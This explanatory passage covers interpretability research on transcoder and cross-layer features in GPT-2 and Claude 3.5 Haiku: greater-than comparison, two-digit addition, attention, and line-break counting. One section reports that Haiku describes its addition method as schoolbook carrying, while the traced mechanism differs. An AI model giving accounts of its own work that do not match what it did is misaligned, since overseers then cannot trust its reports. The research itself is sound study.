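To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching. They replaced the start year with one ending in 01 along a single path and left it unchanged elsewhere. A component that normally favours years after 1737 would then favour years after 1701, and the score would fall. They found that several attention heads, including head 1 in layer 9, bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 do most of the remaining computation. When only these components received the correct year along the traced paths, the model kept 89.5%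 of its score.

MLP10, the MLP in layer 10, raises the logits of later years directly. It has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them one at a time made almost no difference. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, in varying amounts. A neuron that promotes 41 to 99 helps when the start year is 1740, but if it also fires for 1770, it promotes thirty wrong answers. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons, added together, roughly produce the right pattern.

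A transcoder feature has a fixed decoder vector, so it has the same limit. Features could still make the explanation simpler if each one covered a range of start years and promoted the years after that range.

That is approximately what the team found. They ran the model on 100 prompts, one for each two-digit ending, and picked out the MLP10 features whose activation varied most. Head 1 in layer 9 carried the relevant information to these features, in agreement with the earlier study. Features 1954, 21238 and 10437 varied most. Each has its highest de-embedding scores for certain start years, and its effect on the output is to promote the years after them and suppress the years before them.

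The de-embeddings do not use the prompts at all. The team took the layer-0 features with the largest fixed products into these MLP10 features through head 1, and ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token drives them. According to the first version of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, two-digit numbers were almost always among the top five tokens. GPT-2 has more than 50,000 tokens, of which 100 are two-digit numbers, so five random tokens would include one about 1% of the time. However, the team used prompts about wars to choose the MLP10 features and the head, so the result does not show that someone could have found this mechanism from the weights alone.

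The fixed links may also help explain a mistake. Hanna and colleagues found that after "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model still predicts a later year when it should predict an earlier one, and that it uses the same circuit to do so. The MLP10 features respond to the number that head 1 passes to them. If the head attends to that number in both the "started" and "ended" versions of the prompt, and nothing else changes the features' activations much, the output will be the same. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did not trace prompts of the "ended" kind.

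### A handful of features against many neurons

The team then tested whether features give a shorter description of MLP10 than neurons do. They ranked both by how much their activation varied over the 100 prompts, kept the top k and set the rest to zero. The model recovered most of its original score with a few features, while reaching the same level took many more neurons.

The transcoder features scored higher than the neurons until about the 24th feature, when their score dropped sharply and the neurons overtook them. A single feature, 5315, caused the drop, which disappeared when the team left that feature out. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

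Feature 5315 raises the logits of all two-digit numbers by about the same amount. The team suggests that this might be why it hurts performance, but an equal boost cannot be the whole reason. It would leave the odds between later and earlier years unchanged and take probability away from all other tokens. Suppose later years have 70% of the probability, earlier years 10% and everything else 20%, for a score of 0.6. Doubling the odds of every two-digit number relative to everything else would raise the score to 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. The damage must come from the feature boosting some years more than others or from its effect on later parts of the model, such as MLP11, and the paper does not separate these two effects.

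The comparison is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. First, all the scores fall between about 0.65 and 0.85, including the score with MLP10 removed entirely. The model can do much of the task without this layer, so the experiment compares ways of recovering a fairly small difference. Second, setting unused units to zero probably favours the transcoder features, because most of them are already off at any given token, whereas most GELU neurons have some small activity that the rest of the model may rely on.

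Later work suggests that the second point matters. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B. This gave poor results until they trained one linear map to adjust the output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. The greater-than neurons had no such correction, while the transcoder had been trained from the start to work with few active units.

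Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that transcoder features and neurons are often nearly the same. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, a distinct group of features had encoder and decoder vectors that closely matched a single neuron. In the later layers of Gemma models, these features accounted for more than half of all feature activations. Transcoders still did clearly better on narrow patterns. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the best available feature with the best available neuron. The feature's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did.

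Their models come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, whose neurons work differently from GPT-2's, so the results do not show how many of the greater-than features duplicate individual neurons. MLP10 is a late layer, where such matches were most common. A quick test would be to compare the vectors of features 1954, 21238 and 10437 with those of the ten neurons that Hanna and colleagues singled out.

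### The same task with cross-layer transcoders

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the task with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a dictionary with 49,152 features for each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they selected the 16 features that contributed most to it. They then varied the start year and recorded which numbers each feature promoted.

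The graph recovered the outline of the known mechanism without any patching. A dense group of features starts at the last digits of 1711 and leads to the final position, with most of the activity in later layers. Many of the individual features also have something to do with choosing a larger number:

| Feature | Start years on which it acts | Numbers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | All, with little difference between them | Above 12, especially above 60 |
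| 407684 | All, with little difference between them | Above about 15 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |
| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

The analysis did not find a small set of features that together make the output depend on the start year. The two strongest features in the table promote large numbers whatever the start year is. Feature 425104 would promote 62 even if the start year were 1790. Other features act on such a narrow range that they resemble entries in a lookup table. Feature 402486 promotes small numbers, which is wrong for the task, yet it ranked 14th out of 137 in influence.

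The choice of prompt probably explains part of this. After 1711, 88 of the 100 possible endings are later years, so a feature that promotes large numbers is useful and will rank high. A start year such as 1750 would distinguish these features from ones that compare two numbers. Goodfire acknowledges the limitation and suggests that selecting features over many prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did with neurons, might produce a cleaner circuit.

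The activating examples do not always agree with these measurements. On ordinary text, feature 425104 fires just before the largest year in a passage full of dates, including one in Roman numerals, so it seems to really compare the years. On the test prompts, however, its effect hardly depends on the start year. Conversely, feature 349410 acts on only one start year in the test prompts but fires in many other contexts on ordinary text. Goodfire speculates that measuring each feature in isolation misses the way features interact. The measurement also adds up everything a feature writes to later layers and multiplies the total by the unembedding, which leaves out any processing by those layers. Ablating the features would help resolve these disagreements, but Goodfire reports only attributions and examples.

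Some of the features had no obvious counterpart among the neurons. Besides the ones for even numbers and for numbers ending in 2, Goodfire found one that promotes multiples of 5. The feature for even numbers also fires on "and" in "pros and cons" and on "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites that covers contrasting words as well as odd and even numbers. This interpretation rests on a few examples and one set of prompts, and the feature could equally have two unrelated uses. One could test it by steering with the feature in sentences without numbers or fixed phrases and checking whether the model produces opposites.

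The researchers looked only at features in the final position, so they did not examine how the start year reaches that position, or whether a long-lasting "dynasty" leads to larger numbers than a "war". They noticed that these features resemble the ones Anthropic found for two-digit addition in a much larger model, where several rough rules about size and last digits combine to give an exact answer.

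## Addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The addition features Goodfire had in mind come from two papers Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for tracing features through a deep model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model Anthropic had released five months earlier. Addition suits this work because the possible inputs are easy to list. A researcher can run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature fires, which nobody can do for religious text or Python dictionaries.

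### From transcoders to an attribution graph

Single-layer transcoders, one for each MLP, tend to produce long chains of near-duplicate features in a deep model, because many layers amplify the same information. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from them contained a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder shortens such chains by letting one feature write to many layers. The features of layer ℓ read from the residual stream x(ℓ), and the estimate of that layer's MLP output adds up contributions from all the features so far:

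a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU is a ReLU with a minimum threshold. The training loss has the same two parts as before, with the reconstruction error summed over all layers. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. On the Copenhagen prompt, run on an 18-layer research model, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the model builds up its answer through Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers, the shorter graph will not show it.

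Replacing every MLP at once lets errors build up from layer to layer. For a given prompt, the team therefore builds what it calls a local replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* defines by three changes to the original:

- The cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs.
- The attention shares and the normalization divisors keep the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt.
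- An error term at each layer and position adds back whatever the transcoder missed.

The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

With those quantities frozen, features affect each other linearly. The graph's link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

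where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. This is the calculation that Dunefsky and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, extended to features that write to several layers. A feature's score before the threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming links. The graph's other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the likeliest next tokens and the error terms. Nothing feeds into an error term, so a trace that reaches one has to stop.

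Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Instead of the greedy search used for GPT-2 small, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence over all paths. They take the absolute value of every link, scale each node's incoming links so that they sum to 1, and collect the results in a matrix M. The total influence of each node on each other node is then

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

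where M² covers paths of two steps, M³ paths of three, and so on. Suppose the output draws 0.5 of its input from feature P, 0.3 from Q and 0.2 from R, and feature D supplies 0.2 of P's input and half of Q's and R's. D's influence on the output is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35. A search that followed only P would have credited D with 0.10.

By default, Lindsey and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the nodes about tenfold and the links about 500-fold. They then sort the surviving features by hand into groups that play the same role on the prompt, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough. The grouping is subjective, but they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust them to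 fit the results. They say the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and addition is one of the successes.

### Reading a feature from a grid of sums

The prompts have the form "calc: 36+59=", with each addend running from 0 to 99. Haiku gets all 10,000 right. For each feature active on the equals sign, the researchers plot its activity in a grid, with one addend along each axis. The shape of the pattern shows what the feature responds to:

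| Pattern in the grid | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical stripes | One of the addends |
| Isolated points | A particular pair of addends |
| Diagonal lines | The sum |
| Any of these, repeating every ten cells | Last digits only |
| Any of these, smeared out | Approximate values |

The grid covers every case, so on these prompts it describes the feature completely.

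The grids also exposed labelling mistakes. One feature fires when one addend ends in 6 and the other in 9. From its activating examples alone, the researchers had thought it stood for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow. The two are easy to tell apart in the grid, because a feature for sums ending in 5 would fire on 1,000 of the 10,000 cells, including 12 + 13 and 40 + 25, while a 6-and-9 feature can fire on only 200. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse such mistakes must be for features whose inputs nobody can list, such as features for the many gradations of refusal.

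### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| On the two numbers | "about 30", "about 59" | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" |
| What to add | "add about 57" | "add a number ending in 9" |
| Pairs of addends | "about 36 plus about 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
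| The sum | "about 92" | "ends in 5" |

All stages after the first take place at the equals sign. The two paths then combine in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. The feature labels are approximate; the "ends in 6" feature, for example, also fires on "six" and "June".

The rough path only needs to estimate the sum to within five, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92, for example, selects 95 because it is closer to 95 than to 85. The method needs no separate carrying step because the estimate of the whole sum already includes the carried ten.

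The features for pairs of addends, which the papers call lookup table features, look like an unnecessary detour. However, Ameisen and colleagues show that no feature can go straight from the two addends to their sum. A feature's score is a contribution from the first addend plus a contribution from the second, so

score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need high scores for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would then also exceed the threshold, and the feature would fire on it. A feature can detect a single pair, because a high enough threshold makes it fire only when both inputs are present. A later feature can then collect the pairs whose sums end in the same digit. Five pairs have sums ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8.

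The transcoder's weights suggest that the model has such a table in general, not just on this prompt. Over the whole dictionary, the fixed weights between features are hard to interpret because of interference. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest positive weights connect features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens of text. But when the team kept only features that fire on at least ten of the addition prompts, most of the connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 plus 9, 7 plus 8 and so on.

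Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods. Nikankin and colleagues, studying neurons, had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and the graphs also show how the heuristics feed into one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark, working at the same time as Anthropic, started from how models represent numbers and found directions that track a number's size and its remainder on division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of that method, and concede that features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation. Some of their features that resemble periodic waves could be by-products of how the model represents numbers.

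### Suppressing parts of the sum

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the team tested it on Haiku itself. They first ran Haiku normally and recorded the output of every MLP. On a second run, they fed in the recorded outputs up to a chosen layer, but altered them as if a group of features had fired at the negative of its usual strength. From that layer on, Haiku ran as usual, except that attention stayed frozen.

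Suppressing the features "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" shut down the whole last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact, including "about 92". Suppressing "about 30" or "about 59" did the reverse. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 plus 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

When "ends in 6" was suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which does not follow from the graph. That answer keeps the correct tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. If the last digit were just missing, the answers should have been spread over the numbers near 92. If Haiku instead used the remaining digit twice, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. Both results support the claim that the model handles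 size and last digit separately, but neither shows what it uses in place of a suppressed digit.

These tests are also less independent of the graph than they appear, because both use the same fixed weights. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it feeds directly. The informative effects are those further downstream, especially the effect on the answer. The team usually had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting those features to zero leaves the rest of the mechanism in place.

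### Hidden additions in tables and citations

The lookup feature for 6 plus 9 also fires on text with no plus sign. When Lindsey and colleagues read the examples that activate it, they often found a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

- In a table of astronomical measurements, it fires just before the end time of an observation. The earlier observations lasted 38 to 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45.
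- In a business table, it fires before a cost of $35,820. The previous cost was $26,880 and the column had been rising by about $9,000 a month, so the thousands go from 26 to 35.
- In a list of academic references, it fires before the year in "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so adding the volume number, 36, to 1959 gives the year of publication.

In the third example, 1959 appears nowhere in the text, so the model has to supply it from stored information about the journal. The graph for this prompt contains five kinds of feature from the plain addition problems, including "about 36 plus about 60" and "sum ends in 95". They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

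A feature could fire in these places without contributing to the answer, so the researchers intervened on the citation. They gave the model the text up to the first digit of the year, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these probabilities for the rest:

| Intervention | Most likely years |
|---|---|
| None | 1995 (98.6%) |
| Suppress "6 plus 9" | 1997 (54.8%), 1993 (22.2%), 1998 (8.5%) |
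| Replace "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" | 1998 (66.6%), 1995 (18.2%), 1997 (7.2%) |

Suppressing the feature shows that it matters, but almost any damage to the model could make the model less sure of the year. Replacing the feature is a stricter test because it should produce a particular wrong answer. Nine plus nine ends in 8, and the model switched to 1998. In both cases the year stayed in the 1990s, as expected if other features supply the approximate value. The evidence for the two tables is weaker because it consists only of the feature firing where the arithmetic would require it.

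The lookup features account only for the final step, adding the two numbers. It remains unclear how the model detects that a citation requires addition and how it selects the numbers.

Addition features also need to behave differently when a sum is not the final answer. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly gives 27. A lookup feature for 4 plus 5 pushes the model directly towards answering 9, but it also feeds a multiplication feature for 3 times 9. Other features respond to expressions in which a sum is about to be multiplied, and they activate one that seems to mark the 9 as an intermediate result. That feature slightly lowers the score of 9 as an answer. It is uncertain whether this stops the model from answering 9, because the strongest negative inputs to that answer in the graph are error terms, which nobody can interpret.

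### The method the model describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku, in ordinary conversation, to add 36 and 59 and then briefly explain how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. To check whether the new wording had made the model switch methods, the researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before.

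The account is partly right, since the model does combine a 6 with a 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the graph contains no carrying and no separate addition of the tens, and the reply omits the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways, with nothing in training forcing the explanation to match the method. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments made its predictions more accurate.

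The comparison is reliable only if the graph is complete enough, and the error terms could in principle contain a carrying step that the graph doesn't show. But the interventions make it unlikely that carrying is the main mechanism, because a model that depended on it should have stopped computing the tens digit correctly when the last-digit path was shut down.

### Why attention heads look where they do

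The graph shows that attention heads carry information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign but, like the earlier traces, it can't show why the heads attended to those numbers. It also leaves out inactive features, even when the answer depends on a feature being suppressed.

The graph's failure to explain attention is tolerable for 36 + 59, because most of the interesting computation happens in the MLPs, but it makes the graph useless for other prompts. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only a link from the first "Sally" to the answer and doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

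Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published in July, extended the graphs to cover this. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that is looking (the query) and the one it might look at (the key). If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

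score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here i indexes the features at the query position and j those at the key position, a is a feature's activation, v is its decoder vector, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, so the researchers sort them by size and examine the largest.

The team also needs to know which heads matter for a given link. Between two features many layers apart, information can pass through a huge number of chains of heads. They therefore train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer and its strength splits cleanly among that layer's heads. The drawback is that links through an MLP again depend on gradients, which have the limits found in GELU-2L.

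For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that attend back to "Sally" respond partly to names in general and partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. The aunt-and-uncle feature is present on "Sally" because other heads had already moved information from "Aunt" to the name after it. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the important heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

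Another case concerns checking a sum instead of computing one. Asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, Haiku answers "Yes", and if the 5 becomes a 6, it answers "No". On the "23", features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 were active. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, attend more strongly when such a feature is paired with a matching "5" earlier in the prompt, while discordance heads attend more strongly when it is paired with a "6". The model thus seems to check one property that a correct answer should have, and the researchers found no clear sign that it works out the sum and compares it with 23.

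The same heads distinguish "the color of a banana is yellow" from the same statement with "red", and the team tested them on this example by intervention. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only when computing these heads' attention patterns, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". For the sum, the only evidence is the attention patterns and the signs of the feature pairs.

Kamath and colleagues' examples do not include 36 + 59, so what directs the heads on the equals sign to the two addends is still unexplained. Their method also explains attention scores better than it explains attention. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and finding such effects still takes manual inspection. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026), Lee,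 Belinkov and colleagues still described the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, rather than starting from a dictionary of features, and attribute high attention scores to features that line up within one of those parts.

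## Character-count features and the decision to break a line

Anthropic's researchers did explain why particular attention heads attend where they do in one everyday task, predicting line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. Many emails, court rulings and source files are wrapped this way. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the 36 + 59 addition example, performs the task. The researchers found a family of features for the number of characters in the line so far, then found that a single curve describes the whole family more simply.

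Breaking lines at a fixed width is hard for a language model because it receives tokens, not characters. In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it, that would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both right, the model needs the length of the current line, the width limit (which it can only infer from earlier lines) and the length of a word it has not yet written. When the researchers rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

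### Ten features along a curve

The team first tried patching and probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from activations, instead of features, but made little progress. Their probes targeted the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width, and they had not expected the model to store the width only at newline tokens. An attribution graph for the aluminum prompt pointed to better candidates. Two features were active on "called". One seemed to fire when the line held about 35 to 55 characters, and the other when it held about 45 to 65.

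To find the other character-count features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation of each of the dictionary's 10 million features at each character count. The dictionary comes from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features can span several layers. Ten features rise and fall smoothly with the count. Their ranges overlap, so two are usually active at once, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each fire when the animal is in one location.

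Because the ranges overlap, a few features can represent many counts. Suppose one feature peaks at 40 characters and has the decoder vector (1, 0), and the next peaks at 60 and has (0, 1). If the first feature's activation falls as a cosine between those counts while the second's rises as a sine, the sum of their decoder vectors, weighted by activation, moves along a quarter circle, and each count has its own point on it. At 45 characters the activations are 0.92 and 0.38, so the sum is (0.92, 0.38). At 50 both are 0.71, so the sum is (0.71, 0.71).

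The real curve has more dimensions. The team averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which form a twisting curve in that space. Each feature covers one stretch of the curve, and rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors. The 95% figure applies to averages. Single tokens are noisier, and probes that estimate their character counts are typically off by 5 characters.

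The model stores the character count along a curve, though a linear probe can still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. If the 150 counts lay on a straight line, either the vectors for high counts would have to be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve uses fewer dimensions while keeping the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts distinguishable. It also causes interference, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Counts some way apart have vectors with negative similarity, and counts further apart have positive similarity again. The team got the same pattern by compressing an ideal set of 150 vectors into five dimensions.

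Open models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that three directions capture 97% of the variance among the averages in Llama 3.1 8B and 94% in Gemma 2 9B. In both, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the test lines. The match calls for caution because PCA can turn almost any smoothly ordered set of vectors into a wave that spans the data. How the attention heads use the curve is better evidence that its shape matters.

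### Adding up token lengths

Each token's embedding already carries information about its length in characters. Attention heads combine these lengths, and they affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do. Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a simplified head that gives each token since the last newline a fixed share α of its attention and leaves the rest on the newline. The newline contributes nothing. Every other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a size proportional to the token's length, so the output has size

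α × (length of token 1 + length of token 2 + …)

If α is 0.1 and the tokens have 4, 6 and 5 characters, the output is 0.1 × (4 + 6 + 5) = 1.5. The scheme works for up to ten tokens, after which no attention is left to take from the newline.

The real heads are less precise, and each does only part of the computation. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about four tokens after it, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it writes towards counts of 5 to 20 and against counts of 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline, it defaults to a count of about 40, roughly eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

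Other heads do the same but switch away from the newline at different points. Each first-layer head's output lies roughly along a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs is curved. A single head could not produce the curve, because its output is a weighted average of linearly transformed inputs and any curvature comes from those inputs. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Six second-layer heads refine that estimate, raising the R² to 0.97.

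### Comparing the count with the line width

Newline tokens have their own features for the width of the line they end. The model detects that the current line is nearly full using attention heads that the team calls boundary heads. In these heads, the query carries the character count from the current token, and the key carries the line width from an earlier newline. The QK circuit rotates the count and width curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend to the newline shortly before the current line reaches the limit.

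The arithmetic is easy to follow on a circle. Place count i at angle iθ and width k at angle kθ, and let the head turn the count forward by εθ. For vectors of length 1, the attention score is then

score = cos((i + ε − k)θ)

The score peaks when k − i = ε, meaning ε characters are left, whatever the line width. If the counts were represented along a straight line, the score would be proportional to i × k, which rises steadily with the count and has no peak near the limit.

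If θ is 2 degrees, one circle gives a broad peak, and a count ten characters away still scores 0.94. At 6 degrees the same count scores 0.5, but the scores repeat every 60 characters. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 at the peak, 1.44 ten characters away and only 0.5 at the 60-character repeat. This illustrates why a curve in more than two dimensions is useful.

In Haiku's residual stream, the best-matching probe vectors for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of about 0.25. After Gurnee and colleagues passed them through a boundary head's query and key matrices, the similarity was close to 1, with the expected offset. A random head in the same layer produced almost none of this structure. A linear map cannot slide most twisting curves along themselves, so this result supports the geometric account much better than a PCA plot does.

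The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left on the line, but the sum of three distinguishes the two cases. As the number of characters left changes, that sum traces a curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others to produce the curvature.

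### Deciding whether the next word fits

The features that detect an approaching limit appear about a third of the way through the model and don't respond to the length of the next word, but later features do. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature fires when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs are a boundary feature and a "say aluminum" feature. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features suppress the newline when the next word just fits.

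About 90% of the way through the model, the room left on the line and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions. With these as the axes of a graph, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a single linear threshold can determine whether to break the line. On real text, such a threshold predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors come from Haiku predicting the wrong next word.

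This last step is the least complete part of the explanation. The researchers did not work out how the model handles words that span several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths. They also don't know how it combines the widths of earlier lines into one limit.

### Changing the count and misleading it

The team tested the count in two ways. First, they removed its subspace from the activations at one early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. In the second test, they changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt from 42 to another value c by swapping one average for another:

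new activation = old activation − average at count 42 + average at count c

The researchers made this change at three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the token before "called" to match. This altered whether Haiku broke the line, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part. Swapping the average activations for different amounts of room left on the line, within their two-dimensional subspace, also controlled the newline. These results show that the model uses both subspaces, but not that the curve is a better description than the ten features, since the features reconstruct almost the same part of the activations.

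The researchers also ran a test with misleading text. While checking what else the counting heads do, they noticed that some of them, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to the string `@@` in git diffs, a format for listing changes to files. In a diff, `@@` marks a place where a line count might reasonably restart. When the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the heads attended to it as well, and the model failed to predict the newline.

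Researchers tried 180 two-character sequences to see whether other odd strings would disrupt the line-break prediction as `@@` did. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately from its original 0.79 and left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, most of them from code or used as delimiters, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Many of these also drew the heads' attention away. Inserting `@@` also affected Haiku's answers when the prompt asked directly which of two texts was shorter, and those answers were consistent with a count that starts at the `@@`.

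The `@@` result is good evidence for the account of the heads, because the researchers used that account to find an input that breaks the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because they could have chosen the string without knowing that shape.

### A list of features or one curve

Both descriptions cover the whole computation, at different lengths:

| Step | As features | As geometry |
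|---|---|---|
| Count so far | Ten features, two or three active at a time | A point on a curve in six dimensions |
| Comparison with the width | A weight for every pair of count and width features, in every boundary head | One rotation per head |
| Room left | A family of boundary features | A point on a curve in two dimensions |
| Decision | Features that promote or suppress a newline | A straight dividing line |

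If there were also ten width features, describing three boundary heads would take 300 pairwise weights, while the geometric description needs only the two curves and three offsets. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax". They think the feature description is probably true, and that finding any true and understandable description is an achievement, but that someone who stops there understands the model in a needlessly complicated way.

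In "When Models Manipulate Manifolds", the researchers used features to find the mechanism and geometry to simplify it, but they do not conclude that geometry should replace features. Their attempt to start without features failed, and they relied on features alone for the parts of the task that concern meaning, such as choosing "aluminum". Finding the curve also took a lot of researcher time, and it was possible because a program can compute the character count for any text. They describe the result as an existence proof rather than a general method.

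A list of features doesn't show that its members belong together in a particular order. Nothing in the dictionary marks the feature for 35 to 55 characters as the neighbour of the one for 45 to 65. Activating examples don't help much either. Before the researchers tested the features on rewrapped text, they had dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines and could not tell them apart. T-Tech similarly found that automatic labels for position features in open models often sounded plausible but missed what the features track.

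Steering one feature at a time is also misleading when the quantity is continuous. In the quarter-circle example, doubling the first feature at 50 characters moves the point from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 0.71). Its direction now corresponds to about 46 characters, but it is 1.6 from the origin, so it no longer lies on the circle. To move along the curve, one feature has to fall as the other rises. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest this is one reason steering with single features often fails.

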